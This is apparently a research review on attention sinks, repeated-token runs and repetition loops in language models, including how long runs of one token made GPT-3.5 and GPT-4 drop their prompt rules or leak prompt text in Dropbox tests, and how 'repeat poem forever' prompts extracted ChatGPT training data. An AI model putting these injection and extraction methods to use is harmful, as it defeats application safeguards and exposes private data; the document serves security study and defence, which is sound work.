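These measurements confirm that copies in a bare run look like first tokens, and extend the finding to a model that uses ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers attention scores with distance. They don't confirm that the first token's hidden state is enlarged. The main text describes the sink token's hidden state as having much greater variance than the others, but in the same appendix, the first token of ordinary text in Qwen3-4B has a hidden state with a norm of 7.2, less than half that of most later tokens. The difference might come from the layer measured, which the appendix doesn't state.

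Fu and colleagues also plotted attention on runs of "the" in several models. In LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, the sink at the first token disappeared and attention spread across the copies, fading with distance. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-OSS kept the sink. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token before the first layer, so the copies differ from the start and Theorem 4.1 doesn't apply. GPT-OSS has a learned extra term in the softmax denominator. That term's share of the weight shrinks as copies accumulate, so identical tokens no longer produce identical outputs.

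Kiya and colleagues show why the loss of the sink in LLaMA-2 isn't evidence against the circuit that is supposed to create sinks. They gave five models runs of 16 to 256 tokens without a BoS token. Some runs were uniform, and others had one different token in first, second or third place. In Llama 3.2 3B, a uniform run produced massive activations at every position, and attention spread over all of them. If attention is spread evenly, the first token's average share is 21% in a 16-token text and 7% in a 64-token text, both below the 30% threshold for a sink. A uniform run therefore has no sink because the model treats every copy like a first token.

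A single different token in the run changed this. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at the first token and at any copies of the repeated token before the different one, but weakened after it. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at the first position when the different token came first and a run followed. For uniform runs, the share was below 1% at 16 tokens and zero at 64 and 256.

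| Model | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 89% | 78% | 73% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| Qwen2 7B | 79% | 55% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 67% | 15% | 4% |
| Pythia 1B | 62% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

The LLaMA results fit the circuit well. One different token in front kept about 250 copies from competing with the first token for attention, which is plausible if LLaMA-2 needs about 1,000 copies to create a sink. The experiment doesn't test the 1,000-copy figure, because its longest run is a quarter of that length.

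Kiya and colleagues interpret the low figures for Mistral and Pythia as a weaker, more input-dependent form of the same effect. The first token may also lose its sink because later copies start to look like first tokens and share its attention, as they do in a uniform run. This would fit short examples with Pythia, in which the different token and the one after it received less attention than the copies. It would also fit the behavior of a larger, 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, which began writing about 3D printing after Yona and colleagues gave it only 50 copies of "as". Measuring the hidden-state norms of later copies in Pythia over a range of run lengths would help to decide between the two explanations.

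### More than one layer

Kiya and colleagues also tested the causal claim on ordinary text, again without a BoS token. They changed the attention weights so that the sixteenth token attended only to itself in every layer, as the first token must. The share of LLaMA-2's heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to 84%. It rose in the other four models too, though only to 15% in Mistral. This confirms that the sink depends on a token attending only to itself rather than on its being first, and it is the strongest causal evidence for the first half of the circuit.

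When the same experiment was restricted to certain layers, altering only the first three produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, and altering middle or late layers had no effect. Altering the first layer alone was nearly enough in Mistral and Pythia. But in LLaMA-2, the model whose first layer Yona and colleagues describe in most detail, it raised the share only to 2.4%.

The first layer's output is enough to identify which token came first, but in LLaMA-2 that output alone doesn't produce a sink. This is probably because the sink neurons are in the second layer's MLP, which comes after that layer's attention. There the altered token mixes with its neighbors again, which can weaken the mark before it reaches the sink neurons. In both layers, attention adds no different information to a real first token, which has no earlier tokens to attend to, or to a copy in a bare run,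 whose neighbors have the same hidden state.

Kiya and colleagues call this condition value-non-mixing, meaning that every value vector with any weight is the same as the token's own. It describes runs more generally than the explanation based on first-layer heads, since a head's output is the same however it divides its attention among identical copies. The value vectors don't seem to have to be exactly identical in LLaMA-2, though, since "Sch Com" also produced large norms.

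### Sinks without enlarged states

Studies agree on where the enlargement happens in Mistral 7B and Qwen3, but not in Llama 3. Shi and colleagues found that massive activations first appear in the second layer of Mistral 7B, matching Yona and colleagues, and in the seventh layer of Qwen3 models, matching Sun and colleagues. Yona and colleagues put the sink neurons of Llama 3 8B Instruct in the second layer, while Shi and colleagues report the sixth layer for Llama 3.1 8B and the seventh for its instruction-tuned version. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are different releases, and no study has compared them directly.

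Researchers disagree about whether sinks depend on the enlargement. Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from it. In Qwen3-4B, sinks appear consistently in the layers after the seventh, and masking selected coordinates of the first token's state weakened its sink. But they also observed a sink in the seventh layer, where attention runs before the MLP creates the massive activations. They attribute this sink to a direction already present in the hidden state.

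Sun and colleagues tested how attention sinks relate to very large activations by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalization. In the standard model, 46% of heads had a sink and the largest activation was 3,818. Adding a second normalization after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, but 45% of heads still had a sink. Replacing normalization with a bounded function that acts on each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153, while the share of heads with a sink rose to 61%. All three models predicted text about equally well. Disabling weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, raised the largest activation to more than 12,000, but the share of heads with a sink fell to 34%.

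Shi and colleagues' claim may still hold for existing models, which learned to build their sinks from massive activations. But a model trained with different normalization can learn another way to make the first token a sink, so the second half of Yona and colleagues' circuit depends on a design choice that most current models share. The first half depends only on the causal mask and on heads that average values, which models without massive activations also have. Neither Sun and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tested runs of a repeated token, so it is unknown whether a model that has sinks without massive activations would also treat a run like the start of a text.

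## What does a long run in the prompt do to the instructions around it?

A long run in a prompt can make a model ignore the instructions before it, and a very long one can also make it lose track of the question after it. Dropbox engineers found this in April 2023, almost two years before Yona and colleagues described the circuit. The engineers could see only the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not the hidden states.

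### Two questions with a run between them

Breitenbach, Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Don't you (forget NLP)*, asked GPT-3.5 to name the sentient computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and then to explain the meaning of life. The model answered both questions when one carriage return separated them, but only the second when there were 350 or more.

The team at first suspected control characters, though one of their own results already counted against this. On an old terminal, a carriage return moves the cursor back to the start of the line, where new text overwrites the old, and perhaps the model had learned something similar. The real backspace character also moves the cursor back, but GPT-3.5 still answered both questions after 4,000 of them, about as many as it could read at the time. 450 copies of a backspace written out as a backslash and a letter made it skip the film question.

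In August 2023, a Dropbox team published tests of 926 short character sequences in *llm-security* (2023), a public collection of test scripts. For each sequence, a script searched for the smallest number of copies that made the model stop responding to the question before the run. GPT-3.5 stopped after 432 carriage returns, or after 272 copies of the letter "a" with a space in front. The most effective sequences, which included other ordinary letters and symbols, took only 124 copies. GPT-4 took 1,984 copies of "a". Using other questions hardly changed the counts.

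The October 2023 test with "dog" used the same two questions, and GPT-3.5 again ignored the one about the film. "Dog" is an ordinary word and a single token. Breitenbach and Wood concluded that repeating tokens caused this, not repeating control characters or character sequences in general.

### A question-answering prompt

In June 2023, Breitenbach and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a real product, using a fixed prompt of the kind Dropbox was considering for questions about documents. The prompt told the model to answer only from a supplied text, keep to a word limit, ignore any new instructions, and reply "I'm afraid I don't know that, Dave." if the text did not contain the answer. The user's question came last. They set the text to "Hello, this is a test." and put more and more written-out backspaces in front of six questions.

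GPT-3.5 gradually stopped following its instructions and using the supplied text as the run grew longer. With 331 copies, it still gave the fallback reply when asked to name a 1982 science-fiction film, since the text didn't mention one. With 587 copies, it answered "Tron", which is correct but against its instructions. With 1,355 copies, it no longer used the supplied text when asked "What is this?", and with 2,379 it gave its own answer on the meaning of life.

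With about 3,800 copies, the model began answering questions it had not been asked. It treated "What is this?" as a question about a cubic polynomial. When asked for the first 100 words of its prompt, it wrote the first 100 digits of π. A version of GPT-4 that could read 32,000 tokens failed in similar ways, but only with 10,000 or more copies.

Each of these counts is based on very few answers, so a threshold could easily be off by a hundred copies. The order of the failures is more reliable because it follows the same pattern across several questions.

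### What dilution explains

Dilution, the shrinking of the prefix's share of attention, explains the early failures. The rules at the top of the prompt lose influence while the question can still guide the answer, so the model answers from general knowledge. One of those rules is to give the fallback reply, and once the model has lost it, the model has no instruction to admit that it doesn't know.

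Dilution also affects text after the run. When the model starts its answer, the same thousands of copies that draw attention away from the rules at the start of the prompt also draw it away from the question at the end. The question probably stays effective through longer runs than the rules do, because many heads favor recent text, but at some length the model should lose it too.

Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover the tokens after a run. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, proves a result that does. Take two prompts of at most $P$ tokens and follow both with the same $t$ tokens of any text, for example a run and then a question. In a model with $L$ layers, the final hidden states then differ by at most a constant times

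$$\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

provided that the inputs to the normalization layers stay away from zero. The model's probabilities for the next token converge too. Whatever the first question was, a long enough run after it would leave the model with the same answer.

Like the one-layer limit, this bound is too loose to predict a threshold such as 272 or 1,984 copies. Xiang found typical gaps of 17 to 18 between the highest and lowest attention scores in the first few layers of Pythia-160m, a small trained model. With gaps that large, the bound is not informative until the text is more than ten million times as long as the prompt. The measured decay is much faster than the bound requires at these lengths. When Xiang followed two different prompts with the same Wikipedia passage, a tenfold increase in length shrank the difference between the hidden states by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 5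 in trained models.

Instructions therefore lose influence behind ordinary text too, but a run must do more damage than its length alone would cause. Dropbox's product would have been useless if 350 tokens of a document had made GPT-3.5 stop following its instructions. The likely reasons for the extra damage are that the copies share a value vector and increasingly resemble first tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this in GPT-3.5 because its weights are not public. The choice of token also matters a great deal, since 4,000 real backspaces did no harm, unless the service removed those characters before they reached the model.

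Dilution explains what the model loses, but not why a prompt about "accomplishment" leads to an answer about the health of dogs. A plausible explanation is that a model always has to produce a next token, so when it can't use the prompt, it falls back on the kinds of text it saw in training. If the copies also resemble the start of a new text, the model may be in much the same position as with an empty prompt. This would explain why the answers are fluent, since fluency doesn't depend on the instructions. It would also fit the LLaMA-1 output about 19th-century America in Yona and colleagues' appendix, where a model without chat training also changes the subject. But nobody has tested this explanation on the Dropbox answers, and some of them kept a trace of the question, such as the 100 digits of π, which preserve the "first 100" of the request.

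### Where the model has to give its answer

The Dropbox experiments needed at least 124 copies to make the model ignore a question. In *When More Becomes Less* (August 2026), Han-yu Wang found that 30 copies or fewer could make a model worse at producing the repeated word itself.

Each prompt began with a noun repeated 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 30 times. In the adjacent probe, the model predicted the token directly after the run. In the displaced probe, a period and the start of a new sentence, such as "The word I keep thinking about is", followed the run, and the model predicted the next word. Wang recorded the probability of the repeated noun in both probes, using 182 to 258 single-token nouns per model.

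The displaced probe covered thirteen open models. Eleven were next-token predictors from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2, Phi and OLMo-2 families, with 360 million to 14 billion parameters. The other two were ModernBERT models, which fill in a blank using the text on both sides of it. Wang ran the adjacent probe on only three of the thirteen.

In the adjacent probe, the noun became more likely with each added copy up to around 20, then leveled off. In the displaced probe, its probability usually peaked after a few copies and then fell. The table shows results for five of the models, all with the sentence opening quoted above.

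| Model | Copies at the peak | Probability at the peak | Probability at 30 copies | Average loss per noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3 | 0.223 | 0.065 | 73% |
| ModernBERT-base | 3 | 0.668 | 0.372 | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 0.134 | 0.106 | 46% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10 | 0.058 | 0.042 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 30 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 14% |

The last column shows Wang's main measure, the relative drop from each noun's highest probability at any run length to its probability at 30 copies. The probability fell in all thirteen models, by 14% to 73%. It also fell for every combination of model and sentence opening, and in every test in Spanish, Chinese, German and French.

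This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The loss can never be negative, because 30 copies is one of the lengths at which the highest probability can occur, and random variation would be enough to make it positive. SmolLM2-1.7B, for example, has a loss of 14% although its average probability never fell.

The average curves are a better guide. With the opening in the table, they turned down before 30 copies in twelve of the thirteen models. But across all five openings, the average was still highest at 30 copies in at least 15 of the 65 combinations of model and opening, including four of the five for Qwen2.5-7B. Model size doesn't predict the decline. It was larger in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B than in the base model.

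Wang also cut the run from 30 copies to 3 in four models. The noun became more likely in ModernBERT-large and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where its average rank among all possible tokens improved from 75th to 7th. Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear change, and OLMo-2-7B got worse, as expected from its peak at 10 copies.

One test suggests that the decline is not simply a matter of length, although 30 copies do push the new sentence further from the start. The prompt first stated that the answer was the noun, then gave a run, then asked for the answer. When the run repeated the noun itself, three of four models showed a small loss, between 6% and 14%. Runs of "table" or of random nouns produced no rise and fall. Stating the answer also made the loss much smaller than in the main test, so a model depends less on the run when the prompt gives it the information plainly.

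The sentence opening doesn't seem to cause the decline either. "The word I keep thinking about is" might lead the model to a new word, but the decline also occurred with openings that call for the repeated word, such as "The word repeated above is".

It is less clear why the position matters. Directly after a run, the model only has to continue a pattern, and each copy makes the pattern stronger. After a new sentence opening, it has to look back and choose a word that fits. Wang measured the share of last-layer attention that went to the run at that point. It rose from 11% at 3 copies to 47% at 30 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and from 3% to 24% in OLMo-2-7B. The models still became less likely to produce the run's word, so a simple loss of attention can't be the cause. Wang suggests attention sinks and a learned preference for recent text as possible mechanisms, but measured only attention, which isn't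 enough to tell them apart.

In applications, the answer is nearly always in the displaced position, because a question and chat-format markers come between the run and the reply. A model that continues a run correctly may therefore still fail to answer a question about it.

### What application builders risk

An application that pastes user text into a fixed prompt lets the user weaken the rest of that prompt with a long run. The user might get answers the application should refuse, or make it reveal its instructions, which Dropbox reported as a possible result with GPT-4. If the run is in a shared document or transcript, someone other than the attacker may receive a fluent answer to a question they never asked. The damage is greatest when the model's output triggers an action in another system without being checked first.

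Breitenbach and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt made no difference. Dropbox's prompt already told the model to ignore new instructions, but a run of repeated tokens contains no instructions to ignore. Putting the rules after the user's text might help with shorter runs, as putting the question there did, but GPT-3.5 stopped responding to the question too once the run was long enough.

Runs can also be expensive because a model that falls into a loop may write until it reaches its length limit, and the application's owner pays for every token. Breitenbach and Wood therefore recommend capping the length of replies.

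OpenAI began to filter such prompts in late 2023, and it is unclear how far these results apply to current models. Long inputs in general were still a problem in 2025, when Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks such as copying a string of repeated words. The tests did not measure whether a run makes these models forget their instructions. Chroma, a database company, has a commercial interest in the finding because its product helps applications send shorter prompts.

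Builders can also clean the input themselves, but a filter that removes every long repetition would damage source code and binary data, where the repetition may be part of the user's question. A fixed limit on copies doesn't work well either, because the number that caused harm varied more than fourfold between sequences in GPT-3.5 and was several times higher in GPT-4.

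## What keeps a model repeating a token, and what makes it stop?

When a model generates a run of repeated text, the run's length depends on the probability the model assigns to one more copy at each step. This probability rises over the first copies. It can then drop sharply after a few hundred copies of a single-token word, but for longer phrases and whole sentences it often stays so close to 1 that the model continues until it reaches its length limit.

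### Why each copy makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues noticed in 2019 that repetition in looping text seems to reinforce itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it sentences repeated 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random words.

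A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, the average probability rose almost without interruption until it reached a ceiling. It rose faster and higher for sentences that were likely from the start. Greedy decoding is therefore especially prone to loops, because it produces such sentences.

People almost never write the same sentence twice in a row, so the training text does little to directly explain this repetition. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a shortcut of copying what came next when the preceding words have occurred earlier in the text. This helps with names and set phrases but fails when the text to copy is the model's own last sentence.

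These measurements concern sentences, but the effect also occurs with single tokens. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that it begins even when only one token of the context repeats. *Penalty Decoding* (2023) found more reinforcement for short sequences than for long ones in text that models generated freely. Wang's adjacent probe shows the same rise and ceiling for a run of one repeated token.

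### Copying heads and repetition neurons

Researchers attribute much of the copying to induction heads, which are attention heads that complete patterns. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how they work. An earlier part of the model stores in each token's hidden state which token came before it. If the text contains "cat sat" and later reaches "cat" again, the induction head looks for a position whose stored predecessor is "cat", finds "sat", and makes "sat" more likely to come next.

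In a run of "poem", almost every earlier copy follows another "poem", so every match points to the same next token. Diluting the head's attention across more copies therefore doesn't weaken the signal at first. But the signal can't grow much once the copies have nearly all of the head's attention, which would explain the ceiling.

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, summarizes a theory called induction head toxicity. In this theory, induction heads, the attention heads that copy earlier text, dominate the scores for the next token and suppress what other heads contribute. The model's uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, then drops sharply.

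*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy meanings. In its experiments, models with 32 of the token-copying heads disabled paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. This may explain why the LLaMA-1 output moved from "poem" to "poetry" and then "rhyming". If a long run weakened only the token-copying heads, the meaning would persist for longer than the word. Nobody has tested this on runs, and the two kinds of copying are harder to separate when a word is a single token.

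MLP neurons also contribute to repetition. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compared neuron activity in three English models and one Japanese model before and after they began to loop, and identified the neurons that became much more active. Switching these neurons off made the repeated tokens less likely, and activating them made those tokens more likely. According to the survey, these neurons often come after induction heads and amplify their signal. Their role differs from that of the sink neurons in Yona and colleagues' circuit.

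*Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) found directions in the hidden state, called features, that have a similar effect. Activating them increased repetition much more in GPT2-small than in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.1 8B. Removing all the components that cause repetition would harm a model, because models also use induction heads to learn from examples in a prompt. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this trade-off.

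Identical loops can have different causes. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon gave Pythia models the openings of 16,000 sentences and collected the loops that followed under greedy decoding. They then built a second prompt for each loop by writing out its text twice, which made the model produce the same loop again. In Pythia 1.4B, the loops that arose after ordinary text had high probability from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. The loops copied from the prompt started with low probability, which rose sharply near the second cycle, and they relied on a few strong heads. One head promoted the first kind of loop but suppressed the second.

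A run that a user requests is closer to the second kind, since the prompt supplies the pattern. But the comparison is only suggestive, because Mahaut and Franzon left out cycles of a single token. They also found that in the copied loops, the heads that favored a token outside the loop became more numerous and stronger with each cycle, which is relevant to what makes a run stop.

### How long a run should last

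Suppose that a model gives one more copy of the token a probability of 0.998 at every step and uses pure sampling, which can draw any token in the vocabulary. Each step then has a 1 in 500 chance of ending the run. The mean run is 500 tokens, half of all runs end within about 350, and 13.5% ($0.998^{1000}$) go past 1,000. Small changes in the probability have a large effect on run length, with a mean of 100 tokens at 0.99 and 10,000 at 0.9999.

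In a real model the probability changes with the length of the run. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, give the general rule. If $q_j$ is the probability of another copy after $j$ copies, a run that has reached $k$ copies lasts for at least $m$ more with probability

$$P(\text{at least } m \text{ more copies}) = \prod_{j=k}^{k+m-1} q_j$$

Under pure sampling, each probability $q_j$ of repeating the token is below 1, but the run may still never end. If $q_j$ approaches 1 fast enough, the product of these probabilities, which is the chance that the run is still going, stays above some positive number, and some runs would go on forever. The run is certain to end only if the chances of leaving, $1-q_j$, add up to infinity.

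A model that uses pure sampling must eventually leave a run of one token. This is an inference from Theorem 4.1 and Chen and Wang's rule, and neither paper draws it. As the run grows, the hidden state of the last copy approaches that of the token alone, so $q_j$ approaches the probability that the model would give to "poem" after a text consisting only of "poem". This limit is below 1 because softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. The chance of leaving at each step therefore approaches a positive number, so the sum of these chances is infinite, which guarantees an exit.

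The same argument suggests that a long run can make further repetition less likely. Near the limit, every head computes nearly the same output as it would for a single "poem", so the copying heads' output no longer shows that the token was repeated. People seldom write a word twice in a row, so the limiting probability of another "poem" could well be low. Anyone with an open model could check this by feeding it one token, with no BoS token, and measuring the probability that the next token is the same.

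Greedy decoding, by contrast, leaves the run only if another token becomes the most probable. If "poem" is still the most probable token at the limit, even by a little, a greedy model that has come close to the limit will keep writing "poem" until it reaches its maximum output length.

Many applications use a method in between, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9. When the repeated token alone reaches the threshold, it is the only candidate left, which Chen and Wang call a lock. The model in the example above gives the repeated token a constant probability of 0.998, so under top-p 0.9 it would never stop repeating. Low temperatures also prolong runs, because they exaggerate differences between probabilities before sampling. At a temperature of 0.7 and with no threshold, the mean run in the example would grow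 from 500 tokens to more than 7,000.

### Measured run lengths

The team that extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 measured how likely gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related OpenAI model whose token probabilities were available, was to write another copy of a repeated word. After about 250 copies of a one-token word, the probability dropped quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. If the probability stayed constant at 99.8%, 61% of runs would pass 250 copies and 37% would pass 500. The measured drop instead implies that most runs end within a fairly narrow range, because even at 90% a model writes only about nine more copies on average.

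This fits a low limit. Greedy decoding would also end these runs, since a token with a probability below 0.1% can hardly be the most probable. But this is weak support for the inference, because a collapse could have other causes and OpenAI has not released the weights. The length at which the collapse happens probably differs between models, as does the number of copies needed to create a sink.

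For words of two or three tokens, by contrast, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's probability of repeating the word stayed above 99% after several thousand repeats. Dropbox's "poem secret" test with GPT-4 suggests similarly high probabilities, since a model using pure sampling would need a probability of about 0.99994 per token to have an even chance of writing 10,700 tokens. Theorem 4.1 doesn't cover multi-token loops. In a two-token loop, neighboring tokens have different values, so a copying head can still identify which token follows which.

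Loops of whole sentences are even more stable. Chen and Wang repeated sentences and short passages up to 200 times in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and calculated what different sampling methods would do at each step. After 200 repeats, the chance of breaking the loop at a typical token was about 1 in 400 in Llama 3.2 3B and about 1 in 65 million in Gemma 2 9B. Under top-p 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were locked into the loop throughout the last ten repeats, while none were under pure sampling.

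This helps explain why a model that leaves a run can enter another loop, as in LLaMA-1's output about 19th-century America. A loop of two sentences has many different tokens, so the convergence that can end a run of one token doesn't break the loop in the same way.

### Models stuck in loops

Reports from 2025 and 2026 show that newer models still get stuck, mostly on phrases, sentences or strings of digits. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, looped on 62% of them, compared with 7.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.7% for Claude Opus 4.1. With their reasoning modes on, the two commercial models looped on 5.3% and 4.7%. Neither looped on the two ordinary benchmarks used for comparison, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday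 use.

Inside a loop, the entropy of the next-token prediction fell toward zero. Duan and colleagues also found that the hidden states of the same token in successive cycles became almost identical. Hidden states therefore converge in sentence loops too, but to states that predict the next token of the loop. Whether a model stays in a loop or leaves it depends on the next-token probabilities it settles on, not on convergence alone.

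The researchers trace sentence loops to reasoning that gets stuck: the model can't solve the problem but keeps writing, and it produces more and more sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". It attends heavily to these words, repeats the same ideas in new wording, and finally repeats the wording as well. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) gives a related explanation, that a model tends to repeat its earlier choice when it reaches a similar decision point, especially under greedy decoding or at low temperature.

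Google's Gemma 4 models loop on long factual lists. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues at EdgeRunner AI tested four of these models. They asked the smallest to list the 88 constellations, and seven of its eight answers looped. In one answer, entries 48 to 88 were all "Volans". The larger models sometimes repeated a single word or short phrase while reasoning until they reached the output limit. The researchers suspect that some of the longer loops in the larger models occur when a model keeps trying to correct a fact that it can't recall, but their experiments don't establish this.

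In the smallest model, reversing the sign of one neuron's output removed the loops on the prompts used to select that neuron. This suggests that single neurons can strongly affect repetition, although the ranking of the most important neurons varied between looping answers.

The closest case to a single-token run comes from speech. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that listen and talk at the same time, and found that they got stuck on short words such as "yeah", "okay" and "then". The dominant word became more frequent before the loop began, and its frequency kept rising afterward. When the experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the models repeated it over the next 20 seconds, and they repeated it more often when it had been inserted more times. The reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured in text seems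 to occur in speech too.

### Penalties that force an exit

A repetition penalty lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared. A presence penalty subtracts a fixed amount however often the token has occurred, while a frequency penalty subtracts an amount for each occurrence. DRY, a method popular with people who run models locally, penalizes a token that would extend a verbatim repeat of recent text. Its penalty grows exponentially with the length of the longest such repeat.

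Chen and Wang show that whether the penalty keeps growing matters more than its initial size. If the repeated token has probability $q$ before the penalty $d$, and top-p has the threshold $\pi$, the model stays locked as long as

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} - d \;\ge\; \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With $q = 0.998$ and $\pi = 0.9$, the penalty has to exceed about 4.0. The table applies this to a run of one repeated token, assuming $q$ stays at 0.998 and the remaining probability goes to tokens not yet in the text.

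| Penalty | Size after $n$ copies | Copies before the model can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Presence penalty of 1 | 1 | never |
| Frequency penalty of 0.5 | $0.5\,n$ | 9 |
| DRY, default settings, ordinary word | $0.8 \times 1.75^{\,n-3}$ | 6 |
| DRY, newline or asterisk | 0 | never |
| Chen and Wang's count term | $0.8 \times 3^{\,n-26}$ | 28 |

Once the penalty passes the threshold, the model is almost certain to stop repeating the token within a few more copies. With the frequency penalty, at most about 1.5% of runs would continue past the fifteenth copy.

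To protect formatting, DRY gives no penalty to tokens that contain a newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk, so it does nothing against a run of newlines. It is also weaker against repetition in structured text such as tables and dialogue, because a repeated stretch can't extend across the exempt tokens. In Chen and Wang's tests, all 199 loops that survived DRY had at most seven tokens between exempt tokens. Their count term covers these cases by counting how often the same token has followed the same 24 tokens, with no exemptions.

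Some programs base the frequency penalty on only the most recent tokens, 64 by default in llama.cpp. This limit hardly matters for a run of one token, because the copies fill the window and a penalty of 0.5 per copy can still add up to 32. When a model repeats a sentence of 20 different tokens, each token appears in the window at most four times, so the penalty stops at 2 and a strong loop survives. Frequency penalties should therefore break runs of one token more easily than the sentence loops on which Chen and Wang tested them.

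Penalties also suppress necessary repetition. Lazaridis and colleagues found that with a strong penalty of 1.30, a Gemma 4 model writing Rust code replaced the command "writeln!" with "writable!", which doesn't exist. Its standard refusal, "I cannot help with that", became "I cannot help with thus". In Chen and Wang's tests, DRY lowered accuracy on mathematics problems by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points, since derivations reuse the same expressions. When users asked for verbatim repetition, the share of successful answers fell from above 90% to about 10%.

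## How were repeated words used to extract training data from ChatGPT?

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, told ChatGPT to repeat single words forever and extracted thousands of passages that matched existing web text word for word. They spent only $200 on the queries. Showing that the passages came from ChatGPT's training data was harder, because OpenAI has not published that data.

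### Discovery and disclosure

While working on attacks for an unrelated paper on July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT replied very strangely when a prompt contained "and then say poem poem poem". According to *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, the blog post his team published with its paper, the researchers didn't understand what they had found until July 31, when they compared ChatGPT's replies with The Pile, a public collection of training text for language models, and found long identical passages.

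Nasr and colleagues mention several independent researchers who found the same trick in early August but did not realize that the model was reproducing training data. This is understandable, because readers can't tell from a reply alone whether the model copied the text or made it up. For example, BGR, a news site, describes a Reddit user who told ChatGPT to respond with nothing but the letter A. After many As, the reply turned into an advertisement for vet-checked French bulldog puppies with a one-year health guarantee.

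The team sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on August 30. It also warned the makers of the open models it had studied. It published on November 28, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for a fix. By then the original prompt no longer worked. When a reporter tried it for 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused to repeat "poem".

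### Extractable and discoverable memorization

Extractable memorization covers only text that someone can get out of a model without access to its training data. Nasr and colleagues contrast it with discoverable memorization, which covers text that the model reproduces exactly when prompted with the passage that directly precedes it in the training data.

An attacker can exploit only extractable memorization. Discoverable memorization is easier to measure, but the tester needs the training data to do it.

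In earlier measurements, many models could complete roughly 1% of their training data when given about 50 tokens of the true beginning of a passage. But a 2021 attack on OpenAI's GPT-2, by some of the same researchers, had verified only about 600 extracted examples, or 0.00001% of the training data. Perhaps real training text was a much better prompt than anything an attacker could write. Or perhaps attacks had extracted far more than anyone could confirm, since the researchers had checked GPT-2's outputs by hand with Google searches.

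The team repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine open models whose training data are public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had written a billion tokens, then searched its training data for matching text. Between 0.16% and 1.4% of the tokens belonged to copied passages, and each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million different copied 50-token sequences. The original attack had therefore worked much better than it seemed, and the limit had been checking whether the output was copied.

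The two kinds of memorization overlap only partly. Nasr and colleagues compared 16,647 training sequences under both definitions for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with six billion parameters. The model had discoverably memorized 5,010 of them, and 1,799 of those also appeared in several hundred billion tokens of output from random prompts. Another 618 appeared in the output although the discoverable test had missed them. The researchers suspect the test missed them because it used only greedy decoding, which produces only one completion for each text.

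### Matching the output against nine terabytes of text

The team did not have ChatGPT's training data, so it built a substitute by merging four public datasets that other developers had assembled for training language models: The Pile (400 GB), RefinedWeb (1,080 GB), RedPajama (2,240 GB) and Dolma (5,600 GB). After removing duplicate documents, the team had about nine terabytes of text, most of it from the web. If ChatGPT wrote a long passage that also appears in this text, the passage almost certainly existed beforehand, and the simplest explanation is that the model saw it in training.

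This argument depends on what counts as a long match. The researchers looked for accidental overlaps between the datasets and news articles written after the datasets were complete. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, so they doubled that number and required a match to be at least 50 tokens long. They also required the passage to have high entropy, which excludes repeated spaces and lists of numbers. This would presumably also exclude a run of "poem" that happened to match a web page.

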